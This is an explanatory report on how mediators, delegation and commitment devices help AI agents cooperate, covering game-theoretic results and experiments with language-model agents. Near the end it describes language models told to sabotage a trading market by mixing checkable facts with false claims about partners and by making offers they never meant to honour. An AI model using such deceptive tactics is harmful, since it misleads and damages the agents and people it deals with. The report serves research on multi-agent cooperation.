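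It doesn't explain the sessions in which a third of players were strong, because no information was hidden under the rule there. In those sessions, the mediator quit more often than it should have because weak players bluffed, and some strong players posed as weak and then rejected the mediator's proposal. These departures led to many more fights, though each player lost little by them. In the sessions where players had an even chance of being strong, 93% of players when strong and 64% when weak lost less than 5% of the payoff they could have had.

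Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that players clearly gain by being honest and accepting proposals. In the worked case, the mediator could propose an equal split to 25% of mixed pairs and 38% of strong pairs, instead of 37.5% and 50%. A weak party would then gain $0.50 by being honest, and a strong party would gain about $1.11 by accepting an equal split. The chance of peace would be 84.5%, and a strong party would still gain by accepting as long as no more than about 27% of weak parties bluffed. That margin would have been too small in the lab, where the computer treated about 38% of weak players as strong.

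Mediation did better in another experiment. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) studied a game in which an informed player advises an uninformed one, and found that a mediator made the advice more revealing and raised payoffs moderately.

### The price of learning price limits

The main difficulty in the scanner sale is that each side's valuation is secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when a buyer and a seller have private, independent valuations whose possible ranges overlap, and both are free not to take part, no rule can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

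Suppose the mediator has to get an honest report from the clinic and let every worthwhile sale go ahead. It can charge the clinic the dealer's floor, so that the clinic's report affects only whether it buys, not what it pays. By the same logic, it must pay the dealer the clinic's limit. If the clinic's limit is $10,000 and the dealer's floor is $8,000, the clinic pays $8,000, the dealer receives $10,000 and the mediator must supply the other $2,000. Any other fully efficient rule would need at least as large a subsidy on average.

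If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain under this rule is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 average gain from trading whenever the buyer's value is higher. In the scanner sale, with limits spread evenly from $8,000 to $10,000, a deal needs an overlap of at least $500, and the average gain is $281 out of a possible $333. About 44% of the pairs that could have made a deal fail to trade, but they are the pairs with the least to gain.

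This is also exactly what happens in the equilibrium at the start of this section, where the agents shade their reports and the mediator splits the difference. Honest reporting moves the shading from the agents to the mediator, but it can't recover the lost sales.

Making the decision binding wouldn't recover them either, because the theorem also applies to an arbitrator if the parties can refuse to enter the process. Adding more traders does help, because the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A platform that mediated thousands of scanner sales at once might therefore do much better than one that handled each pair separately.

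Under a cruder rule, the mediator names a price of $9,000 and asks each agent whether it accepts. Each agent then does best by answering honestly, whatever it believes about the other, and the rule still achieves 75% of the possible gain.

### When direct talk is enough

Much of the theory concerns an expert who has information and a decision-maker who must act. In the standard version, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert wants the decision-maker to choose a somewhat higher one. The difference is the expert's bias. According to Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, direct talk matches the best mediator only at isolated levels of bias. At a bias of 1/8, a mediator does no better than direct talk. At 1/4, direct talk conveys nothing, while the best mediator can cut the average squared error by a quarter.

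Arieli and colleagues prove that if the receiver has only two possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, a mediator can't improve on long direct talk for either party. With three actions, a mediator can sometimes help both. If there are at least three informed senders, they can talk among themselves to reproduce anything a mediator would do. These results compare mediation with conversations of unlimited length, which are more realistic for AI agents than for people because sending messages takes agents so little effort.

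Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, explain what a mediator adds when it helps. In their example, a seller knows whether a product suits general users or specialists, and only wants as many buyers as possible. There are two general users and one specialist, and each buys if the chance that the product suits them is at least a third. Everyone initially believes there is a 20% chance that it is a specialist product. If the seller talks to them directly, it can do no better than sell to the two general users.

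A platform could instead announce one of three messages: "general", "specialist" or "could be either". If the seller reports a general product, the platform announces "general" two-thirds of the time and "could be either" otherwise. If the seller reports a specialist product, the platform announces "could be either" two-thirds of the time and "specialist" otherwise. After "could be either", buyers think there is a one-in-three chance the product is for specialists, so all three buy. After "general" two buy, and after "specialist" only one does. Either report leads to 7/3 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie, and it sells more than it could by talking to buyers directly. The occasional "specialist" announcement loses sales, but it is the reason buyers believe "could be either".

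If the platform could check the product, it could reach 2.6 sales. Corrao and Dai prove that this gap is general in games where the sender's preferences don't depend on what it knows. In these games, if checking would beat direct talk, a mediator that relies on unverified reports achieves less than it could by checking.

Sometimes a mediator can learn nothing useful even when all the parties have private information. Dai and Merotto studied competing firms that report to a mediator and then set prices. If the firms' private information is about their own costs, no mediator can make their reports informative. A firm with low costs earns more on each sale, so it gains more when its rivals charge high prices. To get truthful reports, the mediator would have to make rivals charge more when a firm reported low costs. But rivals who learn that a firm has low costs expect it to charge less, and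 so want to charge less themselves. If the private information is about demand, reports can be informative, provided that the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

Dai and Merotto cite a real example, RealPage's software, which combined private data from competing landlords and recommended rents. In their model, informative reports never make any firm worse off on average, but regulators worry that firms' gains come at customers' expense.

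### Which assumptions AI agents meet

The optimal rule in the strong-and-weak game requires everyone to know how common strong parties are. Overestimating their share does more harm than underestimating it. If the mediator assumes that half of the parties are strong and the true figure is 45%, weak parties gain by bluffing and strong ones do better by fighting than by accepting an equal split, so the rule fails. If it assumes 45% and the truth is 50%, the rule still works, but the chance of peace is about 81% instead of 87.5%. A cautious mediator should therefore guess low. The share may be easier to estimate where AI agents handle thousands of similar disputes and somebody keeps the records. A rare dispute between two large firms or states may have no such record, which makes rules like the posted price more attractive, because honesty under them doesn't depend on beliefs.

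The mediator must also follow its announced rule even when deviating looks better. If both parties claim to be strong, the rule requires it to quit half the time, even though it could still try an equal split. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator that can't commit to its rule does no better than direct talk. In the Columbia experiment, when half the players were strong, human mediators quit after two claims of strength only 36% of the time. Software can follow a fixed rule, as the computer in that experiment did, though a language model that decides case by case is closer to the human mediators. The agents must also be able to confirm which rule the software is running and that it keeps their reports secret.

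AI agents might calculate better than students, but it isn't obvious that this would produce more peace. At Columbia, strong players accepted nearly 60% of equal splits, even though enough weak players were bluffing to make fighting slightly more profitable. Agents that responded exactly to the same odds would have rejected every equal split. Better calculation helps if it leads all the agents to be honest and to expect honesty from each other. A rule with some margin for error would make that easier.

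Finally, the theory assumes that no party can prove its type. An AI agent might be able to, for instance by letting others inspect its instructions or its principal's evidence. In the worked case, if strong parties could prove their strength, every pair could settle. Two parties of the same type would split the $100 evenly, a strong party would get at least $70 from a weak one, and the mediator would not need to hide anything or quit. Weak parties would average at most $40, compared with $43.75 under the mediator's rule, so they would have reason to prefer a mediator that takes unverified reports.

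## Acting for the parties: delegation to a mediator

An agent that has reported honestly to a mediator can still ignore its advice. This is why recommendations can't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A mediator has more power if the agents let it make their moves for them, following a rule they know in advance.

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) developed the theory of this kind of delegation. Its mediator has a plan for every group of agents that might delegate to it. The plan can coordinate and randomize the group's moves, while agents outside the group choose their own. A mediated equilibrium is an outcome in which each agent does best by delegating if all the others delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a "minimal" mediator, which accepts only the message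 "act for me", can produce every mediated equilibrium.

Suppose two agents have agreed to swap datasets, and each can send a good one (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect). Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Agent A's payoffs are then as follows.

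| | B defects | B cooperates | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A delegates** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If A delegates and B makes its own move, the mediator defects for A, so A gets what it would get by defecting itself. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too. If A moves for itself instead, the mediator defects for B, and A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. The same holds for B, and when both delegate, they swap good datasets.

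With delegation, the mediator can also toss a coin to decide who defects, which failed as advice in Aumann's version of the game. An agent that has delegated can't disobey when it loses the toss, so each gets 3 on average. An agent that refused to delegate would face a defector and get at most 1.

The mediator's threat can be mild. If one agent refuses, the mediator can make the others play their parts in some Nash equilibrium of the original game, and the refuser can then get no more than it would in that equilibrium. So delegation can support any outcome that is better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium. For instance, a mediator could choose strong models for the two firms that sent cheap ones into a contract negotiation, even though one of them would gain only 0.01 by joining.

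*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) gives an example with ten agents, each with a job to run on one of two machines. The slow machine always has a delay slightly above 1. The fast one has no delay unless all ten agents use it, in which case each has a delay of 1. The fast machine is quicker for each agent whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten choose it and are delayed by 1. If all ten delegate to a mediator, it can pick one at random to use the slow machine and send the rest to the fast one, which reduces each agent's average delay to about 0.1. If any agent refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the delegators to the fast machine, so an agent that refuses alone has a delay of at least 1.

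This works because the agents are alike and have the same chance of getting the bad job. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium that reaches the highest possible total payoff. Agents that differ are harder to satisfy. Davis and colleagues found that with two jobs of different sizes, and delays proportional to the load, the best mediated equilibrium can produce up to 21% more delay than the best possible assignment. With other patterns of delay, a mediator may not help at all.

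### When agents leave in groups

A mediated equilibrium only ensures that no agent gains by refusing alone. AI agents might also refuse together, particularly if they are copies of one model or work for the same principal. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off by refusing together. The dataset swap meets this condition because the two agents can't both get more than 2.

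Larger groups don't always pass. Suppose any two agents that name each other and agree on a split receive $100 to share. With four agents, the mediator can form two pairs and give everyone $50, and no two agents could both do better by leaving. With three agents, there is only $100 to divide, so the two that receive the least get at most $67 between them. Those two can both do better by leaving, naming each other and sharing $100.

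Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives the general results for symmetric games. A strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total exists if the game is "balanced", which roughly means that no group can secure more per member than an equal share of that total. Even without balance, a mediator can deter groups of up to k agents if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of agents. For pairs, the number of agents must be even, and for groups of up to five, it must be a multiple of 120. If k! does not divide the number of agents, whether a mediator can deter such groups depends on the game.

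### Commitment without a central mediator

Two parties can sometimes get the same result without an outsider. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), each player chooses a commitment device, which picks the player's move based on the device the other player chose. One example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the same reason that delegating was in the dataset swap.

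Each device has to respond to the other device rather than to that device's move. Otherwise, the rules can contradict each other, as when two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50.

The theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves. It holds that some set of voluntary devices can support, in equilibrium, every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. Suppose two agents can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give way, each gets 0. Fighting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so with advice alone each still gets 2.

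Commitment devices can give them 5 each. Each agent submits the plan "one of us gives way, chosen at random" and a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the result as a coin toss, which neither agent can bias alone. If the agents submit different plans, both fight.

The same devices can also support payoffs of 8 and 2, 2 and 8, or 2 and 2. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players need a lot of coordination to settle on one of these. A mediator with a single published rule could provide it. AI agents could also build such devices themselves, because a program that reads another program's code before acting is one. (What suits the parties may not suit others. Price-matching guarantees are commitment devices too, and they can make charging the monopoly price every seller's best strategy.)

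### How to treat agents that refuse

In the dataset swap, the mediator's threat doesn't hurt a lone delegator, because defecting is also that agent's best move, but in the game of Chicken over computing time it can. A mediator that yields for both agents when both delegate, and holds firm for a lone delegator, can give each agent 6, compared with at most 5.25 from advice. But if one agent delegates while the other refuses and holds firm, the delegator gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have got by yielding.

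A milder rule reduces this risk. If the mediator holds firm for a lone delegator only one time in five, a refuser averages at most 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, still less than 6. A lone delegator facing an agent that holds firm now averages 1.6.

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, proposed dropping the threat altogether. Each agent submits a move and indicates whether it wants to delegate. The mediator works out what every delegator would get if all the agents made the moves they submitted. It then looks for better moves for the delegators, leaving the others' moves alone. If s is the original set of moves, s′ the new one and D the group of delegators, the mediator solves

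maximise Σ u_i(s′) over i in D, subject to u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every i in D.

If both agents in the dataset swap submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator replaces their payoffs of 1 each with 2 each. If only one delegates, nothing changes. McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating to this Pareto mediator is weakly dominant in any two-player game, a guarantee that does not hold for a mediator that punishes. With more players, refusing to delegate can be better.

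The guarantee is relative to what the delegators' submitted moves would have given them, so agents may have a reason to submit aggressive moves. In Chicken, if both agents delegate, each does better to submit "hold firm" whatever the other submits. When both submit it, the mediator gets them 6 each, but they would get 0 if it failed to act.

McAleer and colleagues compared the Pareto mediator with a punishing one in simulations where the agents learned by trial and error. In one simulation, agents booked tables at 300 restaurants, with preferences estimated from Yelp reviews. If any agent refused to delegate, the punishing mediator sent all the delegators to a refuser's restaurant to overcrowd it, which made the delegators worse off too. The Pareto mediator achieved much higher total payoffs, almost matching a central planner that chose for everyone. In another simulation, two agents had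 to balance picking apples against cleaning a river so that the apples kept growing. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing one, because when one agent tried it, the other usually had not.

The restaurant test also covered a mediator that misjudged what the agents wanted because the reviews didn't reveal their strong preferences. The Pareto mediator still improved on having no mediator, and did much better than the central planner, which often sent agents to restaurants they disliked. The option to refuse limited the damage but didn't give the mediator the missing information. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) treats the ability to verify agents' reports as a separate power, and agents that delegate to a mediator without it may still have reasons to lie about their payoffs.

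### Mediators that learn their rule

A person can work out the mediator's rule by hand in a small game, but not in a long negotiation with many possible moves. Ivanov and colleagues trained the first mediators that learned their own rule alongside the agents. Each agent was a neural network that learned only from its own rewards and could either make a move itself or delegate to the mediator. The mediator was another network, which was told which agents had delegated and chose moves for them.

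If the mediator learns only to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegate, agents that don't delegate may take advantage of them. In one of the games, three agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all three. If all of them contribute, each gains 1. But if the mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, the third does better to stay out, because it gains 4/3 while the other two gain only 1/3 each.

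Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out. An agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by joining. If V_i(C) is agent i's expected reward when group C delegates, the constraints are

V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i) for agents in the group, and
V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C) for agents outside it,

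averaged over the groups that might form. In the three-agent game, the best rule is to contribute for everyone if all three delegate, but only three-quarters of the time if two do. The agent that stays out then gains 3/4 × 4/3 = 1 on average, the same as by joining.

The training method gives each constraint a weight, which rises while the mediator is violating the constraint and falls when the constraint is met with a margin. If agents that stay out receive rewards that are too high, for instance, training puts more weight on lowering those rewards. The mediator then learns to contribute less often when only some agents have delegated and it is acting on their behalf. Another network estimates what each agent would have earned by making the other choice.

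With three agents, the trained mediator contributed 77% of the time when acting for two of them and 99.6% when acting for all three, close to the ideal rule. It also worked in larger groups, where the mediator without constraints achieved almost nothing.

| Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator without constraints | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
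| Mediator with constraints | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The length of the delegation also matters. In a game with two steps, cooperating in the first step gave one agent −1 and the other 4, and cooperating in the second gave each agent 2. Mutual defection gave both 0. When the agents could delegate one step at a time, the agent with the −1 payoff delegated in the first step only about 1% of the time. When they had to delegate for both steps or neither, it delegated 99% of the time, because −1 + 2 is better than 0. The longer commitment worked like a package deal in which a party accepts a loss on one issue for a larger gain on another.

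These games were simple enough for Ivanov and colleagues to know the best outcome in advance, and they did not train the mediator to deter groups from leaving together. The results show that a mediator can learn the right incentives, but they don't show that it could find good deals in a complicated negotiation.

Later work has given learned mediators less control. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), the mediator chooses which agent moves first at each step. It favours agents that have led fairly before, so an agent that wants to lead again has a reason to be fair. This incentive disappears in the last step, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer rewards between agents then. The mediator reached the fairest possible outcome in a version of Chicken and came close in a Prisoner's Dilemma, doing better than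 alternating leaders or letting agents vote. Without the threat of transfers, which is a form of enforcement, agents tended to act selfishly at the end.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) lets language-model agents design the mediator. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Any of them could cheat by taking goods and sending nothing back. They voted on the mediator's rule, then decided trade by trade whether to delegate. Over 200 rounds, as programs that always cheated kept joining the market, honest agents earned 1,556 on average with the mediator and 1,209 with communication alone. They earned no more than 1,352 under any of six other arrangements, including contracts and fines.

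Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, the honest agents' earnings ranged from 13% lower to 14% higher, depending on the saboteurs' instructions. Sabotage is unlikely to have caused a 14% rise, so some of the variation may be chance.

### Refusal, rules and control

Agents may not use even a good mediator. In the dataset swap, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to refuse the mediator and defect, because an agent whose partner does this gets 1 whether it delegates or not. As with the message formats, the mediator can fix this by promising a bonus that it never has to pay. If it offers 0.1 to any agent that delegates alone, delegating becomes strictly better whatever the other agent does, so both delegate. Tennenholtz describes work that combines payments and delegation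 in this way to make joining the best choice for both individuals and groups.

A harder problem is who chooses the mediator's rule. Ivanov and colleagues tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can sacrifice itself, giving the first agent 5 and getting nothing. A mediator that only maximises the total always chooses the sacrifice, so the second agent refuses to delegate. The rule with the highest total that satisfies the constraints chooses cooperation half the time and sacrifice the other half. It gives the first agent 3.5 on average and the second agent 1, which is no more than the second gets without a mediator. The trained mediator gave the second agent slightly more, about 1.2. A rule that always cooperated would have given each agent 2, so the agents would have good reason to disagree about which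 mediator to use.

Side payments could make this conflict easier to settle. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a mediator makes binding offers that combine a recommended strategy with payments funded by the other players. The second agent could then sacrifice itself every time in return for 2.5, leaving both with 2.5. The agents would still have to agree on the size of the payment.

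Agents can also vote on the rule, as they did in Ng and Shen's market and in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models. However the rule is chosen, the agents need to use the same mediator. If the two agents in the dataset swap delegate to different mediators that follow the same rule, each mediator sees only one delegator and defects.

The mediator must also control the move. If an agent could delegate and then secretly send a worthless dataset anyway, it would get 3 instead of 2, and the other agent would have no reason to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In practice, the mediator might hold both datasets and release them together, or be the only party able to sign a bid. Control is harder when the action is physical or takes a long time. A mediator could place the clinic's bid for the ultrasound scanner and hold its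 payment, but unless it also had the scanner, it would depend on the dealer to deliver.

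## Experiments in which language-model agents are offered a mediator

In theory, an agent delegates because it can work out that delegating is in its interest. *CoopEval* and Ng and Shen's marketplace study, both from 2026, tested whether language models reach that conclusion. In both studies, the mediator was a fixed rule carried out by ordinary software, not an AI system. The results therefore show whether language models will choose and use a sensible rule, but not whether a language model would mediate well.

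### Agents left to themselves

*CoopEval* used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and with it switched off, the older GPT-4o, and a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. Every combination of models met in four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the dataset swap. The other three were:

- **Public goods.** Three agents each keep 1 point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and is divided equally among all three.
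- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both agents get that many points. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.
- **Trust.** One agent decides whether to invest with another, which decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

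In each game, selfish reasoning leads to a poor result for everyone. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, both agents could name 5, but each would then do better by naming 4, and the same logic leads them down to 2.

Without a mechanism to help them cooperate, the recent models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The average payoff was 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

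Earlier experiments had pointed to reasoning as the cause of defection. In public goods games that Ng and Shen cite, reasoning models had contribution rates of 27–63%, compared with 69–94% for models without reasoning. But in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen model defected with or without reasoning. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single game means defecting. The result is therefore evidence of competence under selfish instructions more than of a selfish character. A firm's negotiating agent might well have similar instructions.

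### Proposing, choosing and using a mediator

In the mediation version of each game, every agent first proposed a mediator by listing the move the mediator would make for its delegators, given how many agents delegated. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw broke ties. Finally, each agent either made its own move or delegated to the winning mediator.

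Delegating to a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. *CoopEval* proves that this still holds when the players must first propose and choose the mediator, which is a theoretical reason to expect mediation to work. The players can reach such an outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning each player's plan remains its best choice at every stage, including stages the plan never reaches.

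The proof works backwards from the agents' final choices. In the dataset swap, let M be the rule under which the mediator cooperates only if both agents delegate. Each agent plans to propose M, vote only for M, delegate if M wins and defect if any other rule wins. If M has won, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If another rule has won, the other agent will ignore it and defect, so defecting is the best reply. Each agent therefore prefers M to win, so it has a reason to propose M and vote for it.

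The same theorem covers contracts, as well as repeated play and detailed reputation records if another round is likely enough. It doesn't show which of these will work best in practice, and it doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the mediator and defects.

CoopEval tested all of these arrangements. In the repetition version, the same agents kept playing together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the reputation versions, agents changed partners and saw records of past play. In the contract version, they proposed and voted on payments attached to each move, and the winning contract took effect if every agent signed it. In the public goods game, for instance, an agent that contributes normally loses half a point, because it gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back. If a contract lets each contributor collect a total of 1 point from the other two agents, contributing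 leaves an agent half a point better off whatever the others do. When all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each ends with 1.5 points.

| Average payoff (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, direct record only | 0.321 | not tested |
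| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps, as might happen if users switched to whichever agent did best. With no mechanism, GPT-4o, which occasionally cooperated, died out. With mediation, models that delegated reliably became more common until the whole population cooperated. The score of 1.000 shows that reliable delegators do well with one another, but it is not evidence that poor delegators improve, because no model learned during the simulation.

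The contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game, where contracts averaged 0.88 on the same scale and mediation 0.47. In each of the other three games, the two were within 0.05 of each other. Public goods was the only game with three players, and a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates is less likely to cooperate in a larger group. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, two agents will both delegate 64% of the time, and three will all delegate 51% of the time.

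Contracts carried a different risk because they move points between agents, so one model could earn more than it would under full cooperation while another lost out. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous, averaged 0.557.

### Poor rules and failures to delegate

A mediator has to withdraw cooperation from agents that refuse to delegate to it. One of the prompts in *CoopEval* shows a Prisoner's Dilemma mediator that instead cooperates however many agents delegate. If one agent delegates, the other gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and 3 by defecting, so it defects.

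Most of the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was 80–89% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often proposed rules that failed in both of the latter games, while Qwen3-30B often did so in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game. One good proposal was usually enough, because the agents could select it by vote. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game.

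Even a good rule doesn't always make delegation the safe choice. In the traveller's dilemma, the best reply to a 5 is a 4 and the best reply to a 3 is a 2, so no fixed move the mediator makes for a lone delegator is best against everything the other agent might do. Delegating is therefore the best choice only for an agent that expects the other to delegate. The trust game has the same problem, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent can safely delegate under the right rule, whatever it expects the other to do.

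The weaker models sometimes failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o averaged 0.243 across the four games with a mediator and Qwen3-30B averaged 0.583, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. Agents could submit probabilities instead of a single choice. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant option but still spread its choice over several moves to remain unpredictable, which makes sense in rock-paper-scissors but not in a game with a dominant option.

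In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude averaged 2.083 and GPT-4o averaged 1.306. An agent can average more than 2 only if it sometimes defects, or has the mediator defect for it, against an agent that is cooperating, so this must have happened in some of Claude's games. For example, suppose one agent always delegates to the mediator and its partner delegates 70% of the time. If the partner defects the other 30% of the time, both average 1.7, instead of the 2 they would get if both always delegated. If the partner instead cooperates on its own 30% of the time, the mediator defects for the agent that delegated, which then averages 2.3 while its partner averages 1.4.

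In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mediators and contracts did well because they are easy to understand. A contract states the new incentives, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Reputation records require an agent to interpret a long history, and adding more history made the results worse. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to the versions tested. For example, reputation might do better if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

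The models are also old by late 2026 standards. The stronger ones mostly delegated when it benefited them, so failure to delegate is probably a smaller problem for current models. Tewolde's team is still studying other dangers, such as strong agents exploiting weak ones and agents that try to deceive.

### A market with planted cheats

CoopEval's games last for one decision, except in the versions with repetition and reputation. Ng and Shen's market is closer to ordinary commerce because its 18 agents trade for 200 rounds and remember who cheated them. A unit of a good costs its producer 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. An agent therefore gains 4 if it makes two units, swaps them for the two goods it needs and consumes those. Goods spoil at 20% a round, so agents can't hoard them for long.

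If both sides of a trade delegate to the mediator, it can exchange the goods itself, so neither side can cheat. Four programs that always cheated joined the market after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, when they made up nearly half of the market.

| Honest agents' average earnings | Rounds 1–50 (no planted cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
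| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change. Mediation's 29% lead over talk alone is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about twice the odd 14% rise they saw under one of their attacks. A few repeated runs would still be much better evidence.

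The cause of the lead is less clear. Only 57.8% of trades went through the mediator, and nobody cheated in the 42.2% that were direct either, so the mediator's handling of trades doesn't by itself explain the lack of cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating in direct trades. Alternatively, agents may have sent doubtful trades to the mediator and traded directly only with partners they already trusted. Direct trades would then look safe because agents had chosen the safe ones.

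The market had fewer trades with mediation (8,330) than with talk alone (12,563). Dividing the honest agents' total earnings by the number of trades gives about 3.4 per trade with mediation and 1.7 without. So the trades were worth more, perhaps because they were larger or because fewer ended in cheating. Some of the benefit was unrelated to the planted cheats, because mediation was already ahead by 41 in the first 50 rounds, before any of them had arrived.

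The instructions may also have encouraged delegation. In every round, agents in the mediation market read that delegation was their strongest protection and that they should use it with partners who had cheated before. When they designed the mediator, their prompt included a sample answer that was already a good rule. It completed the trade if both sides delegated and cancelled it if only one did. The high rate of delegation is therefore partly evidence that the agents followed advice. A run with a neutral description of the mediator would show how much they could work out for themselves, as the agents in CoopEval had to.

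Ng and Shen also wrote six versions of the instructions for their language-model saboteurs. The strongest version cut the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. The saboteurs did this mainly by attacking trust between honest agents. They would mention a real trade, which the listener could check, and add a claim that nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They sent 1,099 such messages and 766 tempting offers they never meant to honour. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

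A mediator can guarantee a trade that two agents want to make, but it can't make them want to trade. The saboteurs were also told to vote for a mediator that gave less protection, but they arrived after round 50 and the vote took place before the first round, so this instruction probably had no effect. A market that let newcomers vote on the mediator might be easier to damage. Ng and Shen define a robust mechanism as one that keeps earnings positive under the strongest attack, relative to a market without a mechanism under the same attack, but they did not make that comparison because they tried the attack only in markets with mediation.

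### Why contracts succeeded in one study and failed in the other

Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than talk alone in Ng and Shen's market, partly because the contracts worked differently. In *CoopEval*, the agents chose one contract for a whole game, and the software made the payments automatically. In the market, two agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, sign it, deliver the goods and deal with any breach. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire without an answer. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents breached 708, or 21.3%.

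The penalty for breaching a contract was 6, regardless of the contract's size. Two units are worth that much to an agent that consumes them, so the penalty may have been too small to deter breaches of larger contracts. After paying a penalty, agents became less willing to sign again. The market with contracts had 2,717 trades, less than a quarter of the number in the market with talk alone.

Agents also had a better alternative to contracts in the market than in CoopEval's one-shot games, where they got almost nothing without a mechanism and a contract could add a lot. In the market, agents met repeatedly and could refuse to deal with known cheats, and they earned 1,209 with talk alone. An honest agent with a reliable partner had little to gain from a contract and could lose by signing one. Agents with contracts were behind from the start, earning 271 in the first 50 rounds against 318 with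 talk alone, so the planted cheats did not cause the shortfall. The mediator, by contrast, charged no fee and needed only one extra action from each side.

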